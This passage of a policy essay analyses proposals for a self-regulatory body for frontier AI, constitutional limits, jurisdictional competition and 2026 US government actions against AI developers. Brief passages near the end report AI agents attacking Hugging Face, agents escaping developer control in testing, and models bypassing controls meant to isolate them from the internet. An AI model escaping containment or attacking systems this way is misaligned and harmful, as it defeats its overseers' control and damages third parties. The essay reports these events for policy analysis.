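A credible public regulator backs all three of the stronger bodies, so none of these cases shows an industry controlling a catastrophic risk without one. *Changing Business as Usual* similarly recommended a version of INPO for offshore drilling that would supplement public regulation and stay separate from the industry's lobbying group. Four cases cannot prove that a regulator is indispensable, and the failures over Davis-Besse, Stanford and Madoff show that self-regulation can fail even with one.

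Each industry also had a disaster before its reforms. Three Mile Island, the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, the crash of 1929 and Bhopal led firms or legislators to accept controls that they had resisted or never considered. The industries survived to make those reforms. Three Mile Island led to the strictest private inspections of all, and it caused no immediate deaths.

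## A self-regulatory body for frontier AI

In 2026 several AI developers asked for a self-regulatory organization, prompted by objections to federal intervention rather than by an accident like Three Mile Island. In June, federal export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive.

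Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed in April that Congress create an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers. Google included the idea in a policy paper in June. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) later worked out the details that other proposals leave open.

### Thirty days before release

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He proposes that the United States set up a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks. Its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. They would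 revise the tests perhaps every quarter, at first with the developers' help. Later the body would write secret tests so that developers could not train a model to pass them.

Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anybody could deploy it in the United States, which would make the plan a licensing scheme with a private examiner. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough. If all the developers had to agree, any one of them could prolong the voluntary stage indefinitely.

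Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grows, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan.

### From the Treasury to a private authority

Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. The new regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to the story, which Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposal was meant to satisfy both financial firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by inconsistent rules. President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Nobody outside the administration knew what the tests would cover, who would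 pay or what the SEC would do.

The SEC has more experience supervising self-regulators than any other agency. But Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and the arrangements for secret work needed to judge whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

Federal backing then faded. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, says the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

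On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

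The proposed body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and others for the leading posts, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. It had not decided who must join, or whether the body would run tests itself or leave them to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also had not set out any enforcement powers.

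The authority had apparently not launched by early December. The White House accord of 29 September kept the country on what Duball calls a self-regulatory course. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and none has the right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The deadline of 31 December probably comes before the new authority could certify any auditors.

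### The design choices

| Choice | Hassabis | Standards Authority, as reported | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Developers above a benchmark threshold | Undecided | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Not reported | A levy on computing power |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Leaders under discussion | Independent majority |
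| Access | Up to 30 days before release | Support for outside tests before release | From training to use, including models kept in-house |
| Dangerous findings | Joint testing with federal agencies and national laboratories | Rules for reporting incidents | Examiners with security clearances |
| Sanctions | No US deployment without a pass, once testing is compulsory | Not set out | Extra tests and monitoring; fines and suspensions from a federal supervisor |
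| Open-weight and foreign models | Same tests if on the frontier | Meta and open-model developers probably not in the first round | Only approved versions, and no votes for foreign firms |

Hassabis would keep raising his benchmark threshold as models improve. This spares start-ups, but a model dangerous enough to test this year could be exempt once several better ones exist, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would avoid that but would cover more developers each year. Thomas's threshold, based on computing power, is easier to apply because a developer knows how much it plans to use before the model exists. He admits that computing power is a poor measure of ability. He would let the federal supervisor change the threshold, since existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves.

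Testing would be expensive. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. At that rate, a staff the size of the nuclear industry's INPO, about 375 people, would cost about $375 million a year, more than three times INPO's whole budget. Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. A levy of 0.1% on $300 billion of spending would raise $300 million. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate so that the industry could not underfund the body by calling for budget cuts.

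Without an independent majority on its board, a self-regulatory body would leave AI developers to judge themselves. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three, but he would also require each new independent governor to win majorities from both groups. On a board of five industry governors and seven independents, three industry votes could keep out a candidate whom all seven independents supported. The rule should produce governors whom the industry respects, as Thomas wants, but it may also exclude the people most willing to stop a release. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that independent governors can acquire new conflicts of interest after they join.

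Hassabis's 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would arguably have complied. If five developers each released a model every two months, the body would carry out 30 reviews a year, and at 30 days each it would have two or three under way at any time. Testing only before release also misses a model's earlier use inside the company, so Thomas would require models for internal use to pass the safety tests too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that developers report confidentially to the federal government each quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and give notice of important changes within four business days.

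Thorough tests of a dangerous model produce results that are themselves dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body holding unreleased models and test results from every leading developer would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If the security agencies controlled the body too closely, it could become a branch of the intelligence services without their legal safeguards. If they were too little involved, the most alarming abilities might go unexamined, and the United States might first learn of them from an adversary. The proposals barely address who should learn of a newly found hacking technique, or whether an agency that wanted to use it could withhold it from the software companies that need to fix the flaw. This is a practical question because the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines, according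 to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

A standards authority without sanctions would be in the same position as the electricity industry's NERC before 2005, which had sound rules but no penalty for breaking them. Thomas would let the self-regulator order more tests or stricter monitoring, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. If each stage took a month, the case would last three months, about as long as one leading developer stays ahead of the next. Whether the developer may sell the model during the appeal could therefore matter more than the verdict.

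An authority that left out open-weight and foreign models would be like Hirshleifer's sea wall with a gap in it. Bloomberg reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled that July, rivalled more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomas would bar American cloud companies and other businesses from offering a foreign model unless the self-regulator had certified it. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests, and a business using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. He concedes that this would control businesses better than individuals, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That is probably true of fraud and faulty advice. The argument is less reassuring about terrorism, because a terrorist could download a model and use it without making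 a declaration.

### Compared with brokers and nuclear operators

AI developers are few and share a reputation, as nuclear operators do. In the earlier example, monitoring a careless rival was worth $4.5 million a year to each of 22 nuclear operators. The same total divided among five AI developers is about $20 million a year each, so each has more reason to monitor the others.

But a scandal at one AI company may also send its customers to the others. A developer that lost $20 billion from damage to the industry's reputation but gained $30 billion of its rival's business would come out ahead. In 1979 a utility had little chance of gaining customers from an accident at a distant plant, because most utilities served their own territories. Thomas sees rivalry as an advantage, since some developer will always benefit from strict enforcement of a given rule against the others. Members therefore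 have a reason to report rivals to the authority, but also to press for rules that mainly burden others. Rivalry also makes INPO's peer reviews hard to copy, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to build its next model. A nuclear engineer who reviews another company's plant learns little that could be used to take its customers.

INPO's reviewers also know what a well-run reactor looks like. AI testers have no comparable measure of a safe model, so a developer that received a poor grade could plausibly blame the test. Thomas proposes a committee of safety officers from all the developers, who could raise concerns directly with the board and could hold a licence from the self-regulator. A safety officer might then refuse to sign a misleading report, knowing that the licence would still be valid at another company. This is one of the better ideas in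 the proposals, because officers could warn the board even without agreement on how to measure safety.

AI most clearly lacks an experienced regulator behind the self-regulator. Thomas would build one from the federal testing centre, which currently has no power to block a release. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, whose new name includes the words "Super Intelligence", had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer on good terms with the president might therefore have little fear of the centre.

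### Public power in private hands

A voluntary authority raises few constitutional questions, because a company can ignore it. Constitutional difficulties arise when the law makes a private body's decisions binding. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, fix working hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the resulting rule, called the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may help to regulate, but a public official must have the final say. The Court took the same view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose private administrator answers to a federal agency.

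FINRA ran into this problem when it tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through an expedited procedure. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC reviewed the merits, because a firm might go out of business before the SEC reached its case. The ruling was preliminary and limited to expulsion, and FINRA could continue with the rest of its proceedings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

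Courts have disagreed more sharply about horse racing, which Congress placed under a private authority in 2020. An appeals court struck down the law in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, but the same court later objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while other courts upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court told these courts to reconsider in light of the telephone case.

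An AI self-regulator could probably test models and draft rules, but an order to take a model off the market would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if a federal agency reviewed it first. For a catastrophic risk, someone must also be able to stop the model during that review. Congress could give the agency an emergency power to stop it, though this would return the most important decision to government.

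According to Thomas, presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a self-regulator would have to get its independence from its private board. He would give the board's governors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. But the board's rules would not be binding until the supervisor approved them, and the president could dismiss the supervisor. A president who disliked the board could therefore have the supervisor reject its rules, refuse its budget and veto its new governors. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor may rewrite rules, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes. These are sensible protections against interference, but they do not help a board whose supervisor refuses to act.

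Kevin Frazier has argued elsewhere for close to purely private governance, but he is more cautious about a self-regulatory body. In the abstract of his paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that government lacks the expertise and speed to judge frontier models. He calls this a serious but incomplete argument for delegating authority to private experts, because self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional obstacles.

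Supervising a private self-regulatory body poses a dilemma, as the Cato Institute (2026) describes. A loosely supervised body uses public power without answering to the public, while tight supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Brokerage has moved steadily towards tight supervision. Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, but after gaps appeared in their performance, it gave the SEC much more control over their rules and penalties in 1975.

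Cato proposes splitting the self-regulator into several bodies. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The federal testing centre would set the thresholds and a minimum standard for every body, while federal agencies would impose or promptly review serious penalties. Of all the plans, this is the closest to polycentric governance. Specialists could improve their own tests, and one body's mistakes would not automatically spread to the rest. But a general-purpose model might need to meet the requirements of several bodies, all competing for the same scarce testers, and no existing department is responsible for loss-of-control risks. Cato also recognises that developers might seek out the most lenient body.

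### Steele's objection and the supporters' reply

Graham Steele, a former financial regulator, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele 2026) that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. The Roosevelt Institute published the piece on 23 September, the day before The Information reported the three companies' plan. Steele asks who gets to decide when and how companies deploy AI models, and fears a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects that companies are using alarm about their own products to ask for more freedom to regulate themselves. She wants public oversight in which workers and civil society take part.

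Critics of self-regulation can find plenty of evidence in finance. FINRA had legal powers, compulsory membership and the SEC's backing, and still missed the Stanford and Madoff frauds. The planned authority would start with none of those advantages. The Roosevelt critics are also right that some questions are not technical. Engineers can estimate how much a model helps a novice make a toxin, but everyone at risk should help decide how much help is acceptable.

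Supporters reply mainly that government is too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contrasts the speed of frontier AI with that of ordinary federal rulemaking. It backs the idea, although the Examiner had published a call to abolish self-regulators a year earlier. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies' rules easier to challenge, so a company can delay a new federal rule by suing. An earlier Lawfare essay presents self-regulation as an answer to a collective action problem, arguing that each developer might accept slower, safer work if its rivals had to do the same, and that a body with compulsory membership could bind them all.

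That last argument supports Thomas's design much better than it supports the Standards Authority, which cannot bind companies that do not join. A voluntary authority that coordinated a slowdown could also face an antitrust suit. Thomas wants Congress to exempt such cooperation from antitrust law. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can protect voluntary agreements between companies. Meanwhile, the government could buy AI only from developers that met the body's standards, once the federal testing centre had approved them.

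Thomas's plan includes a federal supervisor that can write its own rules and punish developers directly, so it is close to what Steele would accept. The remaining question is why the experts should work for a private body, since Congress could let an agency charge the industry, hire engineers at market rates and update its tests quickly. Thomas replies that Congress has never given all of these freedoms to one regulator but has repeatedly given them to self-regulators. Some bank regulators already fund themselves with fees from banks and pay more than the ordinary federal scale, though far less than $1 million a year. Hiring 200 engineers at that salary to oversee about five developers would cost $200 million a year, which is a small sum for the federal government but would be awkward for a member of Congress to defend.

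## Competition between jurisdictions

A national self-regulator would apply one set of rules to the whole country, so nobody could see how a different set would have worked. Some critics of licensing would rather let states and countries choose different rules. People and firms could move to places whose rules they preferred, and governments could copy whatever worked.

The economist Charles Tiebout, who later wrote with Vincent Ostrom about overlapping city governments, worked out the first half of this idea for local services. A town cannot easily find out what its residents would pay for better schools, because each has a reason to understate the amount and let the neighbours pay the tax. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout 1956) pointed out that people reveal their wishes by moving. Parents may pick a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while a golfer may pick one with a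 public course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer people get to what they want.

His model needs seven assumptions:

- People can move freely to the town they like best.
- They know what each town offers and charges.
- There are many towns.
- Nobody is tied to a place by a job.
- No town's services help or harm people in another town.
- Each town has a best size, as when its beach has room for only so many families.
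- Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it do the reverse.

The fifth assumption, that one town's services do not affect other towns, does not hold for AI. Tiebout knew that it often fails, since a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against disease and suffers when its neighbour has poor policing. Where such effects are large, he thought "some form of integration may be indicated". Even without such effects, Calabrese, Epple and Romano found that central provision is often more efficient than competition when towns rely on property taxes, because poorer households crowd into rich towns and pay little tax by living in small homes.

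In 1988 Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab extended the argument to firms. In their model, towns competing for investment choose sensible pollution limits if fairly strict conditions hold, one of which is that the pollution stays in the town. The idea that governments learn from one another's experiments also assumes that any harm stays local. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

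### Two states and other people's harm

Suppose two states compete for an AI industry that brings $10 billion a year in wages and taxes. If they have the same rules, each gets half. If only one has lax rules, it gets $8 billion. Strict rules prevent all serious harm, while under lax rules the industry causes $2 billion of expected harm for every $1 billion it brings in. The state that hosts the developer suffers 5% of that harm, and the other 95% occurs outside both states.

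| State A's rules | State B's rules | A's gain after harm | B's gain after harm | Harm outside both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| Lax | Strict | $7.2 billion | $2 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Strict | Lax | $2 billion | $7.2 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Lax | Lax | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $19 billion |

A gains by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose lax rules and end up $500 million worse off than if both had been strict, while everyone else faces $19 billion of expected harm. If all the harm fell within the state that allowed it, a lax state facing a strict one would lose $8 billion, and both would choose strict rules.

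The example also assumes that firms move readily. If lax rules drew away less than $500 million of business, each state would do better to stay strict.

### Company law, car exhausts and ships

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law governs its managers' duties to shareholders. About two-thirds of the largest companies have chosen Delaware, which earns a large part of its revenue from them. William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in 1974 that Delaware won this business by favouring managers, in a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so a state that let managers cheat them would lose business. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than similar ones elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found three years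 later that the advantage had faded.

Winter's reply works only for people who can refuse to buy the shares. Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1992 that competition between states would produce poor rules for protecting people outside the company, and most victims of a dangerous AI model would be outsiders. Delaware does respond when companies threaten to leave. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and in 2025 Delaware loosened its rules on deals with controlling shareholders.

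In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel found that competition between jurisdictions can also make rules stricter. California set stricter limits on car exhausts than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them rather than lose Californian buyers. Other states later adopted the same limits. Germany, whose carmakers already built cleaner cars for America, pressed for stricter European rules. This "California effect" requires a large market and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in two. It also depended on Congress, which had allowed California to set its own limits. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel some of those permissions.

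Shipowners can register a ship in a country it never visits, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. Such countries attract owners with low taxes and freedom to hire foreign crews, but a wreck usually pollutes another country's coast. In 1999, for example, the *Erika*, a tanker registered in Malta, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil.

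Coastal countries cannot rewrite Malta's rules, but they control their own ports. Under an agreement signed in Paris in 1982, a group of mostly European authorities inspects visiting ships, detains dangerous ones until the owners repair them, and bans repeat offenders. It also ranks flags and inspects ships from the worst ones more often. The share of inspections that ended in detention fell from over 9% in 2000 to under 5% in 2005. Some of the worst ships may have gone to other ports, and port inspectors had let the *Erika* sail. Still, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank among the better flags, so the inspections seem to have made a good record valuable even to countries that compete to register ships.

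### What a developer can escape by moving

A firm can choose which company law or ship registration rules apply to it by choosing where to register. It can avoid exhaust limits and port inspections only by giving up business in the places that impose them. AI rules can take either form. A company can avoid a limit on experiments in a data centre by running them elsewhere, but a rule about models offered to Californians also binds a developer in Texas.

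Uber escaped a rule of the first sort in 2016. California revoked the registrations of 16 of its self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended the company's tests. Arizona changed course because the harm happened there, and it would have had much less reason to do so if the victim had been in another country.

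State laws on frontier AI largely apply according to where a model is offered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and covers models that a company develops or offers in the state. Illinois sets rules for its yearly audits on who can see the results, how long developers keep them and what they publish, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California and Virginia have also passed laws on private verifiers.

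A state can influence how products are made elsewhere by regulating what is sold within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in tight cages, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A state could similarly ban sales of a model whose developer had skipped certain tests during training.

A rule about sales does not cover a model that its developer uses only for its own research. To cover those models, a state would need a rule tied to the place of development, which a company can avoid by developing its models elsewhere. Moving hundreds of engineers out of San Francisco would be expensive, but a developer can rent computers in another state without moving anyone. A rule about sales is also no better than a national licence at keeping out free models from abroad.

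### Threats, departures and missing products

AI developers threaten to leave jurisdictions more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. The next year OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53, could drive companies out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that leaving would not help because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

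OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. This is weak evidence about whether regulation drives companies away, because SB 53 would still apply to them if they moved.

Companies have more often delayed or withheld products from strict markets. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the European Union in July 2023, months after launching it in Britain and the United States. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could interpret images from the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025. The companies blamed privacy or competition rules, so these cases are weak evidence of how they would respond to rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

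The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer trained them. Its strictest duties, including safety testing and incident reports, apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused.

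Vogel's condition about versions suggests that European rules about how developers train and test models will spread further than rules about product features. A developer can cheaply switch off one feature in France, but training separate frontier models for Europe and America would be very expensive. Still, a company could use a model at home for months and complete the European paperwork only when it wanted European customers.

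### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Federal pre-emption means that national law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republicans considered another attempt that November, which Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, opposed. President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

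- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal consumer protection law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

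None of these is a statute, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI more. But pressure worked in Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law. The original act never took effect, so its effectiveness was never tested.

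Congress may decide in 2027 which AI rules states can set. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have banned state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Their later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still regulate how businesses and people use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

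In return, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The power would cover the in-house models that states struggle to reach, and a developer could not avoid it by moving from California to Nevada. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and enforce the duties.

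In November, Trahan proposed returning to a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. If a state required incident reports within a day but no audits, a developer and a safety group could each plausibly claim that the federal rule was stricter.

General laws would remain in force under either version, and California is already using some. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over a July incident in which, according to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, for roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in testing more than 80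 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $400,000, which would matter far less than a court order to change how it tests.

### One state's rules for everybody

Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review that states should not make AI policy for the country. A Texan who must obey a Californian law cannot vote out the legislators who wrote it, and cannot escape it by moving if it applies everywhere. Frazier adds that separate state laws are costly even when their texts match, because courts and agencies will interpret them differently, and that legal fees for even a new privacy policy can take up about a tenth of a start-up's monthly budget.

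His constitutional claim looks weak after the pork case, in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down a law merely because it changed how farmers worked in other states. The cost to start-ups is also a poor objection to the frontier laws, because their main duties fall on very large companies. For instance, SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework.

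The complaint about accountability is stronger. Tiebout's fifth assumption fails here in another way, because rules rather than harm spill over the border. But the complaint also applies to lax states, since a Californian endangered by a model built in Texas did not elect the Texas legislature. A national law would answer both complaints.

Supporters of one national rule say it is burdensome to comply with what Representative Erin Houchin calls "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Opponents reply that a single rule ends experimentation, so if Congress gets it wrong, no state will have tried anything better. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained to Roll Call that the June draft would create a federal ceiling and stop states from dealing with new harms.

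This is a good argument for a floor, though the frontier laws make poor experiments. In Tiebout's model, each family lives under one town's rules, so an observer can compare towns. OpenAI must obey the laws of California, New York and Illinois at the same time. If it became more careful in 2027, nobody could tell which state's law had caused the change. When developers cannot escape a rule by moving, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. States can still learn simpler things from one another, such as whether 72 hours is long enough to write a useful incident report.

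Frazier prefers to experiment through regulatory sandboxes, in which the state offers companies lighter penalties in exchange for information. Users must have a quick way to report problems, and the state can ask different companies to test different safeguards. In Utah, a company called Doctronic has such an agreement, which lets its AI system renew prescriptions for some common medicines. Doctors check the early renewals in each class of drug. Wrong prescriptions are frequent enough to count and mostly hurt patients in Utah, so the state can learn from them and stop the trial.

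Most evidence that sandboxes work concerns business outcomes. A study of Britain's sandbox for financial technology found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining, but this does not show that their customers were safer. A sandbox for dangerous AI abilities would also have to contain the model. In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that the models in its July test had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

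## Whether private rule-making disperses power

Critics of licensing hope that private arrangements will spread power. If one office approves every model, whoever controls that office can reward friendly developers and punish the others. Under private arrangements, a developer that falls out with one auditor or insurer can try another.

### Washington and two developers in 2026

The United States had no licensing law in 2026, but officials still kept models off the market and punished a developer they distrusted.

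In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the Pentagon put its Claude models to "all lawful uses". Anthropic, which objects to lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, refused. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it.

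Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). An extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the majority relied on the timing. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through two years of public advocacy for limits on AI, and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. The majority may be right about the motive, but its reasoning still lets the government penalise other developers for the terms on which they sell, even if it may not punish them for their opinions.

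On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by shutting off both for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it saw had uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could find.

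Officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", telling Fox Business that Amazon's experts had got past the safeguards and that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. The officials may have known something they could not disclose, but outsiders had no way to check.

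The department lifted the controls after 18 days. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

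OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to a request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June it released the model to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. It released the model generally on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the delay may have made the model safer. But a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing.

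*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball complained that it had "no consistent rules". Critics also pointed to the lack of published criteria and an appeal process.

### Would a licensing law have helped?

Critics of licensing can argue from these events that officials who already treat developers this way should not get a veto over every release. Supporters can reply that the officials acted arbitrarily because no statute specified how they should act. Anthropic sides with the supporters and wants government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

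A good licensing statute would have entitled Anthropic to reasons and a hearing. It would also have given officials a routine opportunity to delay every new model, without having to find a security power that applied. Unless Congress also limited export controls, a hostile administration could use both those controls and the licensing statute.

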